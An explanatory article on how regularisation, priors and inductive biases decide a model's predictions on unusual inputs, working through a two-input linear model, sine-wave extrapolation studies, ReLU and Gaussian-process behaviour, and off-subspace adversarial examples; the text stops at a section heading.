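# Regularisation, priors and inductive biases as a defence against weird inferences on unusual inputs

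## Why training data leaves a model's behaviour on unusual inputs undecided

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, the training data, and people then use the function on other inputs. This usually works for inputs close to the examples. For inputs unlike any of them, the training data may do little to determine the output, because many settings of the weights reproduce the data equally well but give different outputs, sometimes wildly different, on the unusual input. Which of these settings training arrives at then depends on something other than the data.

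A *weird inference* is a prediction on an unusual input that follows from a rule consistent with the training data but not the rule anyone intended. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner settle on one solution over another that fits the data equally well. *Regularisation* is a change to training that accepts a somewhat worse fit to the data to get a preferred kind of solution. A *prior* is a probability distribution over weights, or over whole functions, that the modeller fixes before seeing the data. According to AISafety.info, which writes introductory material on AI safety, these concepts matter beyond statistics because a system that learns human values from examples will probably meet situations unlike the examples, and its inductive bias then determines what it does.

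### A model with two inputs

Suppose every training example has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y. In all of the examples x2 happens to be 0, and y = 2·x1. The model is linear, with prediction w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training minimises the sum of squared errors. Since x2 is 0 throughout, the second term drops out of every example, and the sum becomes

Σ (w1·x1 − 2·x1)²

which does not contain w2 at all. The data fix w1 at 2 and put no constraint on w2. On the input (1, 3) the model outputs 2 + 3·w2. That is 2 if w2 is 0 and 302 if w2 is 100, and some value of w2 will produce any other number one cares to name.

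The training inputs here all lie on a line (x2 = 0) in a two-dimensional plane. That line is the *training manifold*, the small region of input space, often of low dimension, on or near which the training inputs lie. The input (1, 3) is off it. Inputs drawn from the training distribution are *in-distribution*, and inputs from a different one are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs met in use and those met in training. It is a *covariate shift* if the correct answer for each input stays the same. If x2 starts to vary once the model is in use, that is a covariate shift, because the model meets new inputs but the correct answer for (1, 3) has not changed since training.

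More data of the same kind does not help, and neither does the standard theory of generalisation. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of why very flexible networks predict well, describes that theory's central assumption that training examples and new inputs are independent draws from one distribution. In the two-input case, every further draw also has x2 = 0, so a model with w2 = 100 makes no error on any of them. Weird inference is therefore a separate fault from *overfitting*, where a model fits the noise in its examples and does badly on fresh examples of the same kind. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a fitted approximation's validity on the training distribution does not extend beyond it.

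### The classical argument that learning needs a bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. He argued that a learner without bias cannot generalise beyond its examples. If it keeps every possible rule that fits them and answers only where all those rules agree, it can answer only for inputs it has already seen, because the rules disagree on every new one.

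*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the current version of the argument by counting functions from n possible inputs to k possible outputs. If a learner has observed the correct output for m of the inputs, each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the observations. For any unseen input, the same number of those functions, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹, produce each possible output.

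One worked example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. In the observed data, 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would say that 0 goes to 0, on the rule f(x) = x. But the rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also matches all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible outputs for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each.

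Ebtekar and colleagues show that a prior that gives every function the same probability rules out learning anything about unseen inputs. After any number of observations, each of the k possible values at an unseen input still has probability 1/k.

Results of this kind are called *no free lunch* theorems, and the best known are David Wolpert's. In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) scored algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. He showed that, when the score simply counts right and wrong answers, any algorithm beats any other on as many target functions as it loses to it. This holds even when cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on held-out data, is compared with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the worst. The result counts all target functions equally, but in *What is important about the No Free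 Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that this uniform distribution over problems is a tool for proving things and that the theorems do not advocate believing in it. They establish that an algorithm's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems that actually occur.

However, the two-input example uses squared error, and Wolpert found that for losses of that sort, some distinctions between algorithms exist before any data is seen. One reason is that if the answer could be anything between 0 and 10, a guess of 5 has a smaller squared error on average than a guess of 10. This advantage comes from hedging, which requires no learning.

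Critics have also objected that the theorem applies only when test inputs never overlap with training inputs, which is rare in practice. This objection seems reasonable for ordinary test sets, but it is much weaker for unusual inputs, which are a problem because they don't overlap with the training data.

### Gradient descent and the L2 penalty

Plain gradient descent leaves w2 at its starting value. It changes each weight in small steps, each proportional to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The error does not depend on w2, so that slope is zero and w2 never changes. Networks usually start from small random weights. If w2 happens to start at 0.8, it finishes at 0.8, and the prediction on (1, 3) is 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. Networks trained on real data can also contain weights that do not affect the training error.

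The usual remedy is *weight decay*, or an *L2 penalty*, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. Training now minimises

Σ (w1·x1 + w2·x2 − y)² + λ·(w1² + w2²)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. For w2 the first sum is still flat, so the penalty acts unopposed and each step multiplies w2 by the same factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a start of 0.8 falls to about 0.29 after 100 steps and about 0.005 after 500. For w1 the data push back. The minimum is at w1 = 2·S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared x1 values, so with S = 100 and λ = 1 the model ends with w1 = 1.98. The prediction on (1, 3) is then about 2.

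The penalty has two effects here. It worsens the fit by moving w1 to 1.98, when 2 fits the data best, and it selects one value of w2 from those that fit equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues, following earlier work by Mikhail Belkin and others, use "regularisation" only for methods that sacrifice fit, and "inductive bias" for the preference that selects among models that all fit perfectly. In deep learning that preference is often *implicit*, meaning that it comes from the training algorithm without anyone having designed it.

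Theorists know the implicit bias of gradient descent for linear models. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, that solution has w2 = 0, the same result as with a vanishingly small L2 penalty. If w2 starts at 0.8 instead, gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to its starting point, which has w2 = 0.8.

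The distinction between explicit regularisation and implicit bias became prominent after experiments in 2017 by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who switched the common regularisers for image networks on and off. With all of them off, the networks fitted their training images and still did well on new ones, only slightly worse than before. The networks also fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. So the architecture alone did not rule out bad solutions, and explicit penalties did not account for most of the networks' success on new images. Researchers turned to implicit bias, an explanation that Sterkenburg and colleagues still regard as incomplete in their 2026 review. This work concerned new images similar to the training images, so it does not show what the same bias does on inputs unlike the training data.

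A modeller can also settle w2 by leaving x2 out of the model. The remaining rules all have the form w1·x1, and the data determine w1, so the answer for (1, 3) must be 2. What the data leave open therefore depends on which rules are under consideration. Rocha and colleagues used this fact on a synthetic task. A model restricted to the exact form of the true rule could answer 56.3% of far-off queries definitively from the training data, while ensembles of deep networks gave confident wrong answers to those same queries. The restriction worked because the assumed form was correct, which was not something learned from the data.

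### Priors, penalties and averages

The L2 penalty has a second reading, as a statement of belief. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the weights w after seeing the data D, called the *posterior*:

p(w | D) = p(D | w)·p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior and p(D | w), the likelihood, is the probability of the data under those weights. The *MAP solution* (for maximum a posteriori) is the single set of weights with the highest posterior density. Finding it means minimising −log p(D | w) − log p(w), since p(D) does not depend on w. If the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², the first term is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². If the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², the second term is (w1² + w2²)/(2τ²), plus a constant. Multiplying through by 2σ² gives

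Σ (errors)² + (σ²/τ²)·(w1² + w2²)

which is the L2 penalty with λ = σ²/τ². A narrow prior means a heavy penalty. The correspondence is general, as Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, a statistical primer for physicists, explain: the negative logarithm of any prior acts as a penalty, and a flat prior gives no penalty.

Yet the MAP solution keeps only the peak of the posterior. A *Bayesian model average* uses all of it, averaging the prediction over every setting of the weights, each weighted by its posterior probability:

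p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w)·p(w | D) dw

where x* is the new input and y* its output. Take the prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently for each weight. The likelihood does not contain w2, so the data leave its distribution exactly as it was and the posterior for w2 is still N(0, 1). With enough data to pin w1 at 2, and leaving output noise aside, the prediction 2 + 3·w2 has mean 2 and standard deviation 3. On (1, 0) the standard deviation is practically zero, and on (1, 30) it is 30.

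So the penalised model and the average both give a central value of 2 on (1, 3), but only the average also gives a spread to show that the value is uncertain. Nothing distinguishes the penalised model's output there from its well-supported answer on (1, 0). The size of the spread depends on the prior, though. If the modeller had given w2 a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the spread on (1, 3) would be only 0.3, with the same lack of evidence.

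Comparing distributions like these calls for a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which for distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·log( p(x)/q(x) )

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and it is not symmetric. From a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to a fair coin it is about 0.37 nats; in the other direction it is about 0.51. For w2 the divergence between posterior and prior is 0 nats, which is a precise way of stating that the training data carried no information about it.

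An *anchoring penalty* increases with a model's distance from a reference model, often the model from which training started. The distance can be measured between the two models' weights, internal features or outputs, commonly by KL divergence when the outputs are probabilities. Weight decay is the special case in which all the reference model's weights are zero.

### The assumption inside a penalty

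Now suppose the true function is y = 2·x1 + x2. The training data are unchanged, since x2 was 0 in every example, but the correct answer on (1, 3) is 5.

| Method | w2 after training | Prediction on (1, 3) | If truth is 2·x1 (answer 2) | If truth is 2·x1 + x2 (answer 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 too high | 0.6 too low |
| L2 penalty (MAP) | 0 | about 2 | about right | about 3 too low |
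| Bayesian model average | N(0, 1) | mean 2, standard deviation 3 | mean correct | one standard deviation from the mean |

The penalty gives a misleading result here. The arbitrary starting value gives a closer one, but only by luck (a start of −0.8 would have given −0.4), and under the average, 5 is at least unsurprising. Shrinking w2 to zero was sensible if x2 is the reading from a faulty sensor that has no bearing on y. But if x2 measures how far the room is from its usual temperature, and the laboratory's thermostat never let it vary, shrinking w2 to zero discards a real effect that the experiment could not have revealed.

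Whether smaller weights make a simpler rule depends on how the inputs are described, so the penalty can't be justified just by saying that simpler rules are more likely to be true. Suppose the modeller had been given the same examples as the total x1 + x2 together with x2. In training the total equals x1, so the data look identical, and the same penalty again removes the weight on x2 and leaves a weight of about 2 on the total. On (1, 3) the total is 4 and the prediction is about 8. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the choice of description is part of the inductive bias, and they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation.

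According to Ebtekar and colleagues, experience with earlier problems can supply the right bias only if the learner already has some bias, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it. They propose favouring rules that a short program can express, given all the information already at hand. No computer can run the ideal version of this method exactly, but they prove that another method can predict better than the ideal only to the extent that the other method's code already contains information about the data. Wolpert had objected that earlier arguments from program length simply assume a particular prior. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the starting bias comes from outside the data, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks and is mostly about whether this bias is better justified than others.

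A regulariser is therefore an assumption about unseen inputs. Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* reaches the same conclusion for learning in general, that anyone who fits a function to a training set and relies on it elsewhere is assuming something about the physical universe. In the two-input case, the assumption is that x2 has no effect on y. This cannot be tested on the training set, so checking it requires looking at where x2 comes from.

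## Continuing a sine wave beyond the training range

The two-input example had a gap because one input never varied. A model with a single input has a similar gap outside its training range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* using a simple curve, y = sin(x).

Each model was trained on 128 noise-free points with x between −π and π, then tested against the true curve at 128 points between π and 3π. The training range holds exactly one cycle of the wave, so a model cannot learn from the data that the curve repeats.

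Another curve fits the same data almost as well. It is the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine, which keeps the first five terms of the infinite series for sin(x):

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

Over the training range, the root-mean-square difference between the sine and the polynomial is about 0.0016, and the largest difference, at x = π, is 0.007. Outside that range, the sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

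### One network, two descriptions of the input

The main model was a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. One version received x as input, and another with the same architecture and training points received the pair (sin x, cos x). Aguilar and colleagues measured error as the average absolute difference between the model's output and the true curve, divided by the curve's average absolute value, so a model that always outputs 0 scores 100%.

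Within the training range, both versions had an error of 0.3%. Beyond it, the error stayed at 0.3% for the version with the pair but rose to 155.9% for the version with raw x. That version's predictions were off by about 0.99 on average, on a curve that stays between −1 and 1, and always predicting 0 would have given a smaller error.

The pair (sin x, cos x) gives the position of a point on a circle, and x goes once round the circle every 2π. At x = 5π/2 the pair is (1, 0), the same as at π/2, in the middle of the training data. Every test point coincides with a point in the training range, so the network never has to extrapolate. One of the features, sin x, is also the target. Ordinary linear regression on the pair needs only two noise-free points to find the right weights, 1 and 0, and its error is 0.0%. So the experiment is no evidence that the network discovered anything about waves.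 It shows how much the choice of input features can affect predictions outside the training range without affecting the training error.

Two pretrained models gave similar results. TabPFN, a network for predicting a column of a small table, takes the training examples as part of its input and answers without any change to its weights. Its error beyond the range was 226.2% with x and 0.1% with the pair. TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster of time series, did much better from the raw series alone, with an error of 8.9%, and reached 1.0% when it also received the pair. Pretraining had probably already biased it towards repeating curves. When Aguilar and colleagues fed it values of the polynomial, it still continued them roughly as a sine wave.

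Every model in the table below learned from values of the sine. The last two columns show how the same predictions score against each of the two curves.

| Model | Input | Error in range | Error beyond, if the sine is true | Error beyond, if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Tanh network | (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Linear regression | (sin x, cos x) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
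| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN | (sin x, cos x) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | x | not given | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| Sparse polynomial fit | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |

If the true function is the polynomial, the periodic features do about as badly as a constant 0. They worked on the sine because it is periodic. The sparse polynomial fit used a method called SINDy, which here could combine powers of x up to the ninth. It has very large errors if the true function is the sine, but when it learned from the polynomial's values, its error against the polynomial was 0.0%. The network on raw x did not come close to either curve.

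### What points inside the range can settle

Could some cleverer procedure have told the sine from the polynomial using only points inside the training range? With noisy data, the answer depends on three numbers. Suppose one of two known curves generated n examples, and each output carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let ε be an upper limit on the root-mean-square gap between the curves over the training distribution. A procedure looks at the examples and names a curve. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues states that its chance of being right, under whichever curve suits it less, is at most

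Φ(√n·ε / (2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bound has to concern the less favourable curve, because a procedure that always answers "sine" is right every time the sine is true and never otherwise.

The worse of the two chances of being right, one for each curve, cannot exceed their average, so it is enough to bound the average. For fixed inputs, the n outputs form a point in n-dimensional space, which the noise scatters around one of two centres, one for each curve. No procedure has a higher average than picking the nearer centre, which is right with probability Φ(S/(2σ)), where S is the distance between the centres. S² is a sum of n squared gaps between the curves, so its average over random inputs is at most n·ε². As a function of S², Φ(S/(2σ)) is increasing and concave, so its average over the inputs is at most Φ(ε√n/(2σ)), which is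 the bound.

With n = 100, a gap of ε = 0.01 and noise of σ = 0.1, √n·ε/(2σ) is 10 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. No procedure, including cross-validation or comparing training errors, can therefore guarantee the right choice more than about 69% of the time. With n = 10,000 and the same gap and noise, the expression is 5 and Φ(5) is 0.9999997, so the bound is no longer a practical limit.

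The gap between the sine and the Taylor polynomial is 0.0016. With 128 points and noise of 0.1, the bound is about 54%, barely above chance. Raising it to 95% would take around 42,000 points.

But the sine experiment had no noise, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is empty in that case. The two curves differ by 0.004 at x = 3, so a single exact reading there would distinguish them. The proposition therefore does not explain the 155.9%. The network had enough information to rule out the polynomial, and in effect it did so, since its continuation followed neither curve. Exact data can rule out a particular alternative, but infinitely many other curves still pass through all 128 points, and the network's inductive bias led to one of them.

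The proposition still applies if one assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems. Both candidates are smooth, simple to write down and nearly equal on the data, so assuming more smoothness doesn't help to choose between them.

### What data just past the boundary adds

A few examples from outside the range can help a great deal. The curves are 0.007 apart at π, 0.03 apart at π + 0.5 and 0.14 apart at π + 1. With ten readings at π + 1, again with noise of 0.1, picking the nearer curve is right with probability Φ(√10 × 0.14 / 0.2), or about 99%. No procedure could guarantee more than a 54% chance of being right from 128 readings inside the range.

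Aguilar and colleagues tested the idea with 200 slightly noisy points from a sine wave on [−π, 0]. They compared four linear regressions with different features: (sin x, cos x), powers of x up to the seventh, powers of x up to the ninth, and x alone. Cross-validation within the training range selected the periodic features in 244 of 300 runs (81.3%) and the seventh- or ninth-degree polynomial in the other 56. Scoring the candidates on 100 points from [0, π] instead selected the periodic features in all 300 runs.

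That second interval was as wide as the training range, which is generous. Narrower intervals worked less well, even with 100 points in them. An interval 5% as wide as the training range led to the right choice 90% of the time, and one 0.6% as wide did so only 66% of the time, which is worse than cross-validation. The interval has to extend far enough for the differences between the candidates to be detectable despite the noise.

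The method also requires labelled examples from outside the original range, which are often unavailable. It only moves the boundary outwards, because two curves that agree up to the new boundary can still diverge beyond it.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

The tanh network on raw x levelled off outside its data, as its units do. A ReLU unit instead applies a function that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Along any straight path away from the origin, each ReLU unit in the first hidden layer eventually stays on or stays off, and from then on its contribution is linear or constant. The same reasoning applies to each later layer in turn, so the output of any ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line along such a path. In principle, the point where this happens could be far beyond any input that matters.

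Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, addressed that question. Their theorem concerns a network f with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared error. Pick any direction v and consider the points t·v as t grows. The theorem states that

f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v) → β·h

for any step h > 0, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the slope within δ of β, t needs to grow only in proportion to 1/δ.

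The proof applies in the *neural tangent kernel regime*, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by infinitesimally small gradient steps. No real network meets those conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time, and the predictions usually became straight almost immediately beyond the training data.

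Experiments by Rocha and colleagues suggest why it happens so soon. A ReLU network approximates a curve by joining straight pieces, and training places the joints where the examples bend. Past the last example, there is no training error for another joint to reduce, so the last piece continues in a straight line. For y = x² on [−3, 3], the final piece has a slope of about 6, so the network predicts about 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives 27, but the correct value is 36. The sine has a slope of −1 at π, so a network that kept to that slope would predict about −6.3 at 3π, where the true value is 0.

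This bias suits some targets. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same regime, the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the training set grows, provided its inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors grew when some input coordinates took only positive values or when one was constant. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can also continue y = |x| almost without error, because |x| consists of two straight lines and the training data can include parts of both.

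Changing the activation function replaces one assumption with another. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough, but failed on other targets. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, extrapolate linearly, as ReLU networks do. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on x² over [−3, 3] and evaluated it at x = 200, where it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

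Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about unlimited growth to networks that predict an unbounded quantity and have no normalisation layers, because Kang and colleagues had found that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often behave differently. As the inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of these networks tend towards a constant, which is roughly the best single answer for the whole training set. In ReLU classifiers, however, linear growth can produce very high confidence far from the data. Neither unlimited growth nor a constant output indicates that the input is outside the training data, but the constant may be more dangerous because a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion than an extreme one.

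### Gaussian processes and the choice of kernel

A *Gaussian process* makes the assumption about unseen inputs explicit. It is a prior over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The modeller specifies a mean, usually 0, and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. Conditioning on the observed values, using the standard rules for Gaussian distributions, then gives predictions at all other inputs.

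The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where s is the prior standard deviation of the function at any one input and ℓ is the *length-scale*, the distance over which values stay related. At a distance of three length-scales the correlation is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. Suppose s = 1 and the only observation is a noise-free 1 at x = 0. The prediction at 3ℓ then has mean 0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.9999, practically the same as if there had been no observation.

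With many observations at inputs x1, …, xn, the predicted mean at a new input x* is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the terms k(x*, xi). Closely spaced data can produce large weights, which may continue the curve for a few length-scales past the boundary. But each term shrinks to zero as x* moves away from the data, so the prediction eventually returns to the prior mean.

For the sine with ℓ = 1, most of the interval from π to 3π is far enough from the data that the mean is close to 0, which is no better than a constant 0 by the error measure above. But the prediction also has a spread, which grows back to s. With s = 1 the prediction is roughly "0, give or take 1", a fair description of a sine wave for someone who does not know that it repeats. It would be a poor description of the polynomial, which reaches 796 at 3π. As with the weight w2 in the two-input example, the spread far from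 the data comes from the prior.

A modeller who does expect repetition can use a periodic kernel,

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−2·sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²)

where p is the period. Two inputs exactly one period apart have correlation 1, however many periods lie between them and the data, because every function the prior allows repeats exactly. With p = 2π, the prediction at 5π/2 is the prediction at π/2, and with dense, accurate data it is close to 1 with almost no spread. The error beyond the range equals the error inside it. If the polynomial is the truth, though, the model still predicts 0 at 3π with almost no spread, and is wrong by 796. The squared-exponential kernel would at least have given a wider spread there, though nowhere near wide enough.

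Feeding (sin x, cos x) to the ordinary squared-exponential kernel also produces the periodic kernel. The squared distance between two points on the circle is 4·sin²((x − x′)/2). Substituting this for (x − x′)² in the squared-exponential formula gives exp(−2·sin²((x − x′)/2)/ℓ²), which is the periodic kernel with p = 2π. So for a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, choosing these input features is equivalent to choosing a periodic prior. The infinitely wide network in the theorem of Xu and colleagues is similar, since training it is equivalent to regression with a particular kernel. That kernel produces the network's straight lines, much as the squared-exponential kernel produces the return to the mean.

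Input features can change a network's predictions without adding information. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of bodies under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. The networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. The error fell when they replaced some blank inputs with the gravitational pull between each pair of bodies, which they calculated from numbers the network already had. With the pull supplied, what remained to learn was nearly linear.

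### Correct features are necessary but not sufficient

Aguilar and colleagues ran a similar test on real planets. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its average distance a from its star and the star's mass M. With T in years, a in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and M in solar masses, and neglecting the planet's own mass, T = a^1.5·M^−0.5. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear equation:

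log T = 1.5·log a − 0.5·log M

The training set was 1,881 planets from NASA's Exoplanet Archive with *a* below 0.5, and the test set was 481 planets with *a* between 0.5 and 20. Linear regression on log *a* and log *M* recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, with errors of 4.2% within the training range and 3.8% beyond it. The tanh network on untransformed *a* and *M* had errors of 6.9% within the range and 79.0% beyond it.

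Even with the correct features, log a and log M, the network's error rose from 4.4% within the training range, about as good as linear regression, to 60.9% beyond it. Logarithms compress distances but don't wrap them round, so log 20 still lies well outside the training data, where a tanh network levels off. A ReLU network might have suited this target better because it continues in a straight line. Extrapolation requires both good features and a model that continues correctly in terms of them.

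The reverse mismatch also occurs. For the target sin(x)·cos(2x), Aguilar and colleagues supplied the sines and cosines of x and 2x as features. Linear regression had an error of about 82% beyond the training range, because no weighted sum of those four features equals the target. The tanh network, which can approximate products of features, had an error of 2.5%.

Features that are nearly right can extrapolate badly, and the training error may not show it. In a test with a periodic function of two inputs, Aguilar and colleagues set the frequency of the features 10% too low. The root-mean-square error beyond the training range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, about half of the 0.554 that raw inputs gave. Inside the range, the wrong frequency fitted slightly better (0.004 against 0.008), so choosing by training error would have selected it. In another test, with four interacting inputs, periodic features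 for one, two or three of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60. Using none gave 0.35, so a partly correct prior did worse than raw inputs.

Training did not reliably find the right frequency by itself when Aguilar and colleagues tested this on sequences whose labels repeat every 64 steps or more. They gave a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, either the exact period or four adjustable frequencies. With the exact period, it made almost no errors on positions beyond the training range. With adjustable frequencies, it could still represent the right rule and fitted the training positions perfectly, but its average error on later positions was between 33% and 67%, depending on the period. The results varied so much from run to run that some runs probably found the period and others missed it entirely.

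The evidence for "not sufficient" is stronger than the evidence for "necessary". "Necessary" is harder to assess because Aguilar and colleagues allow the correct assumption to come from the architecture or pretraining as well as from the features, which is how they explain TimesFM doing fairly well on raw x. Almost any success would then count as a sign that the right assumption was present somewhere. If the claim is about features alone, their planet data complicate it, because TabPFN's error beyond the training range was 27.6% with both correct features and only 20.8% when the star's mass was left untransformed.

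## Weight decay and input directions that never varied in training

The sine experiment had one input variable, and its unusual inputs lay outside the training range. A digital image has hundreds or thousands of input variables, one for each pixel value, so it can also be unusual by differing from the training images in a direction in which they never varied. The weight w2 in the two-input example applied to one such direction, and a neural network can have hundreds of them.

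These directions matter for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. An adversarial example is *off-manifold* if the alteration moves it away from the training manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that ordinary training leaves simple networks vulnerable to off-manifold alterations, and that weight decay reduces this vulnerability.

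### Why the unused weights never move

The network in their analysis takes an input x with d coordinates and computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ·σ(wᵢ·x)

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons, σ is the ReLU function and wᵢ is the list of d weights belonging to neuron i. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Each output weight uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m, at random, and stays fixed. Gradient descent changes only the wᵢ, which start as independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1/d, a standard choice. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·N(x))) for an example with label y.

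All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P, a flat region through the origin such as a line or a plane. P has d − ℓ dimensions, and every training input is zero in the remaining ℓ directions, which are at right angles to P. Each weight vector wᵢ has a part inside P and a part at right angles to P, written ŵᵢ.

The derivative of N(x) with respect to wᵢ is uᵢ·x if neuron i is active on x, and zero if it isn't. The gradient of the loss on x with respect to wᵢ is this derivative times a single number, so it is always a multiple of x. Every training input lies in P, so every gradient step does too, and ŵᵢ keeps its random starting value however long training runs.

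*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) had already described such a "frozen subspace" of weights. The argument also covers the first layer of a deeper fully connected network, because the gradient for a first-layer neuron is always a multiple of the input. But it depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If all the data lie on the line x2 = 2·x1, every gradient points along (1, 2), but Adam's steps point roughly along (1, 1), which is partly off the line. The unused weights can then change, but the labels still don't favour any particular value for them.

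### How steep the network is off the subspace

The frozen weights have no effect on inputs in P, because ŵᵢ·x is zero there. They start to matter once an input leaves P. Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues concerns the slope of N at a point x₀ in P, counting only the ℓ unused directions. If k of the m neurons are active at x₀, the length of this off-subspace gradient is at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

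with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights.

The proof starts from the off-subspace gradient, which is the sum of uᵢ·ŵᵢ over the active neurons. The ŵᵢ had no influence on training or on which neurons are active at x₀, so they are still independent Gaussian vectors. Each term has ℓ coordinates with variance 1/(md), and adding k of them gives coordinates with variance k/(md). The squared length is therefore kℓ/(md) on average. The theorem's bound is half of this, to allow for random variation.

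If half of the neurons are active and half of the directions are unused, the bound is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2), or about 0.35. For an input with 784 coordinates, the chance that the gradient falls below this bound is less than one in ten billion.

A slope of 0.35 is large for inputs of this size. If each of the 784 coordinates is about 1, the input has length of about √784 = 28. If the output at x₀ is 1 and the slope stays constant, a step of about 2.8 in the steepest unused direction would bring the output to zero. That step is a tenth of the input's length and would move the input no closer to the examples of the other class.

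### From a steep slope to a flipped label

But the slope does not stay constant, because neurons switch on and off along the way. To prove that the label really flips, Melamed and colleagues constructed a specific perturbation. For a point with a positive output it is

z = α·( Σ ŵᵢ over neurons with negative uᵢ − Σ ŵᵢ over neurons with positive uᵢ )

where α sets the size. Adding z to x₀ changes the input of neuron i by ŵᵢ·z. For a neuron with a negative output weight, this is α‖ŵᵢ‖² plus some overlap with the other neurons' random vectors. The first term is positive and about α·ℓ/d, while the overlap is only about α·√(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the first term dominates. Every active neuron that lowers the output then lowers it further, and no neuron that raises the output gains anything. With a large enough α the output becomes negative. For a point with a negative output, the same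 perturbation works with its sign reversed.

The direction of z depends only on the frozen weights, so one direction works for inputs throughout P, and only the length has to be adjusted. The theorem puts the necessary length at no more than

8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to N(x₀). If the ratios m/k′ and d/ℓ stay fixed as the number of input coordinates grows, this limit grows only with the output, whereas the length of a typical input grows as √d.

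The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For an input with 3,072 coordinates, of which 98 directions are in use, it applies only to networks with at most 8 hidden neurons. If two of the eight count towards k′, the limit on the perturbation is about 46 times the output. The input itself has a length of about 55, so the theorem guarantees very little here. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof technique, and much smaller perturbations were enough in their experiments.

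### How close image data come to a flat subspace

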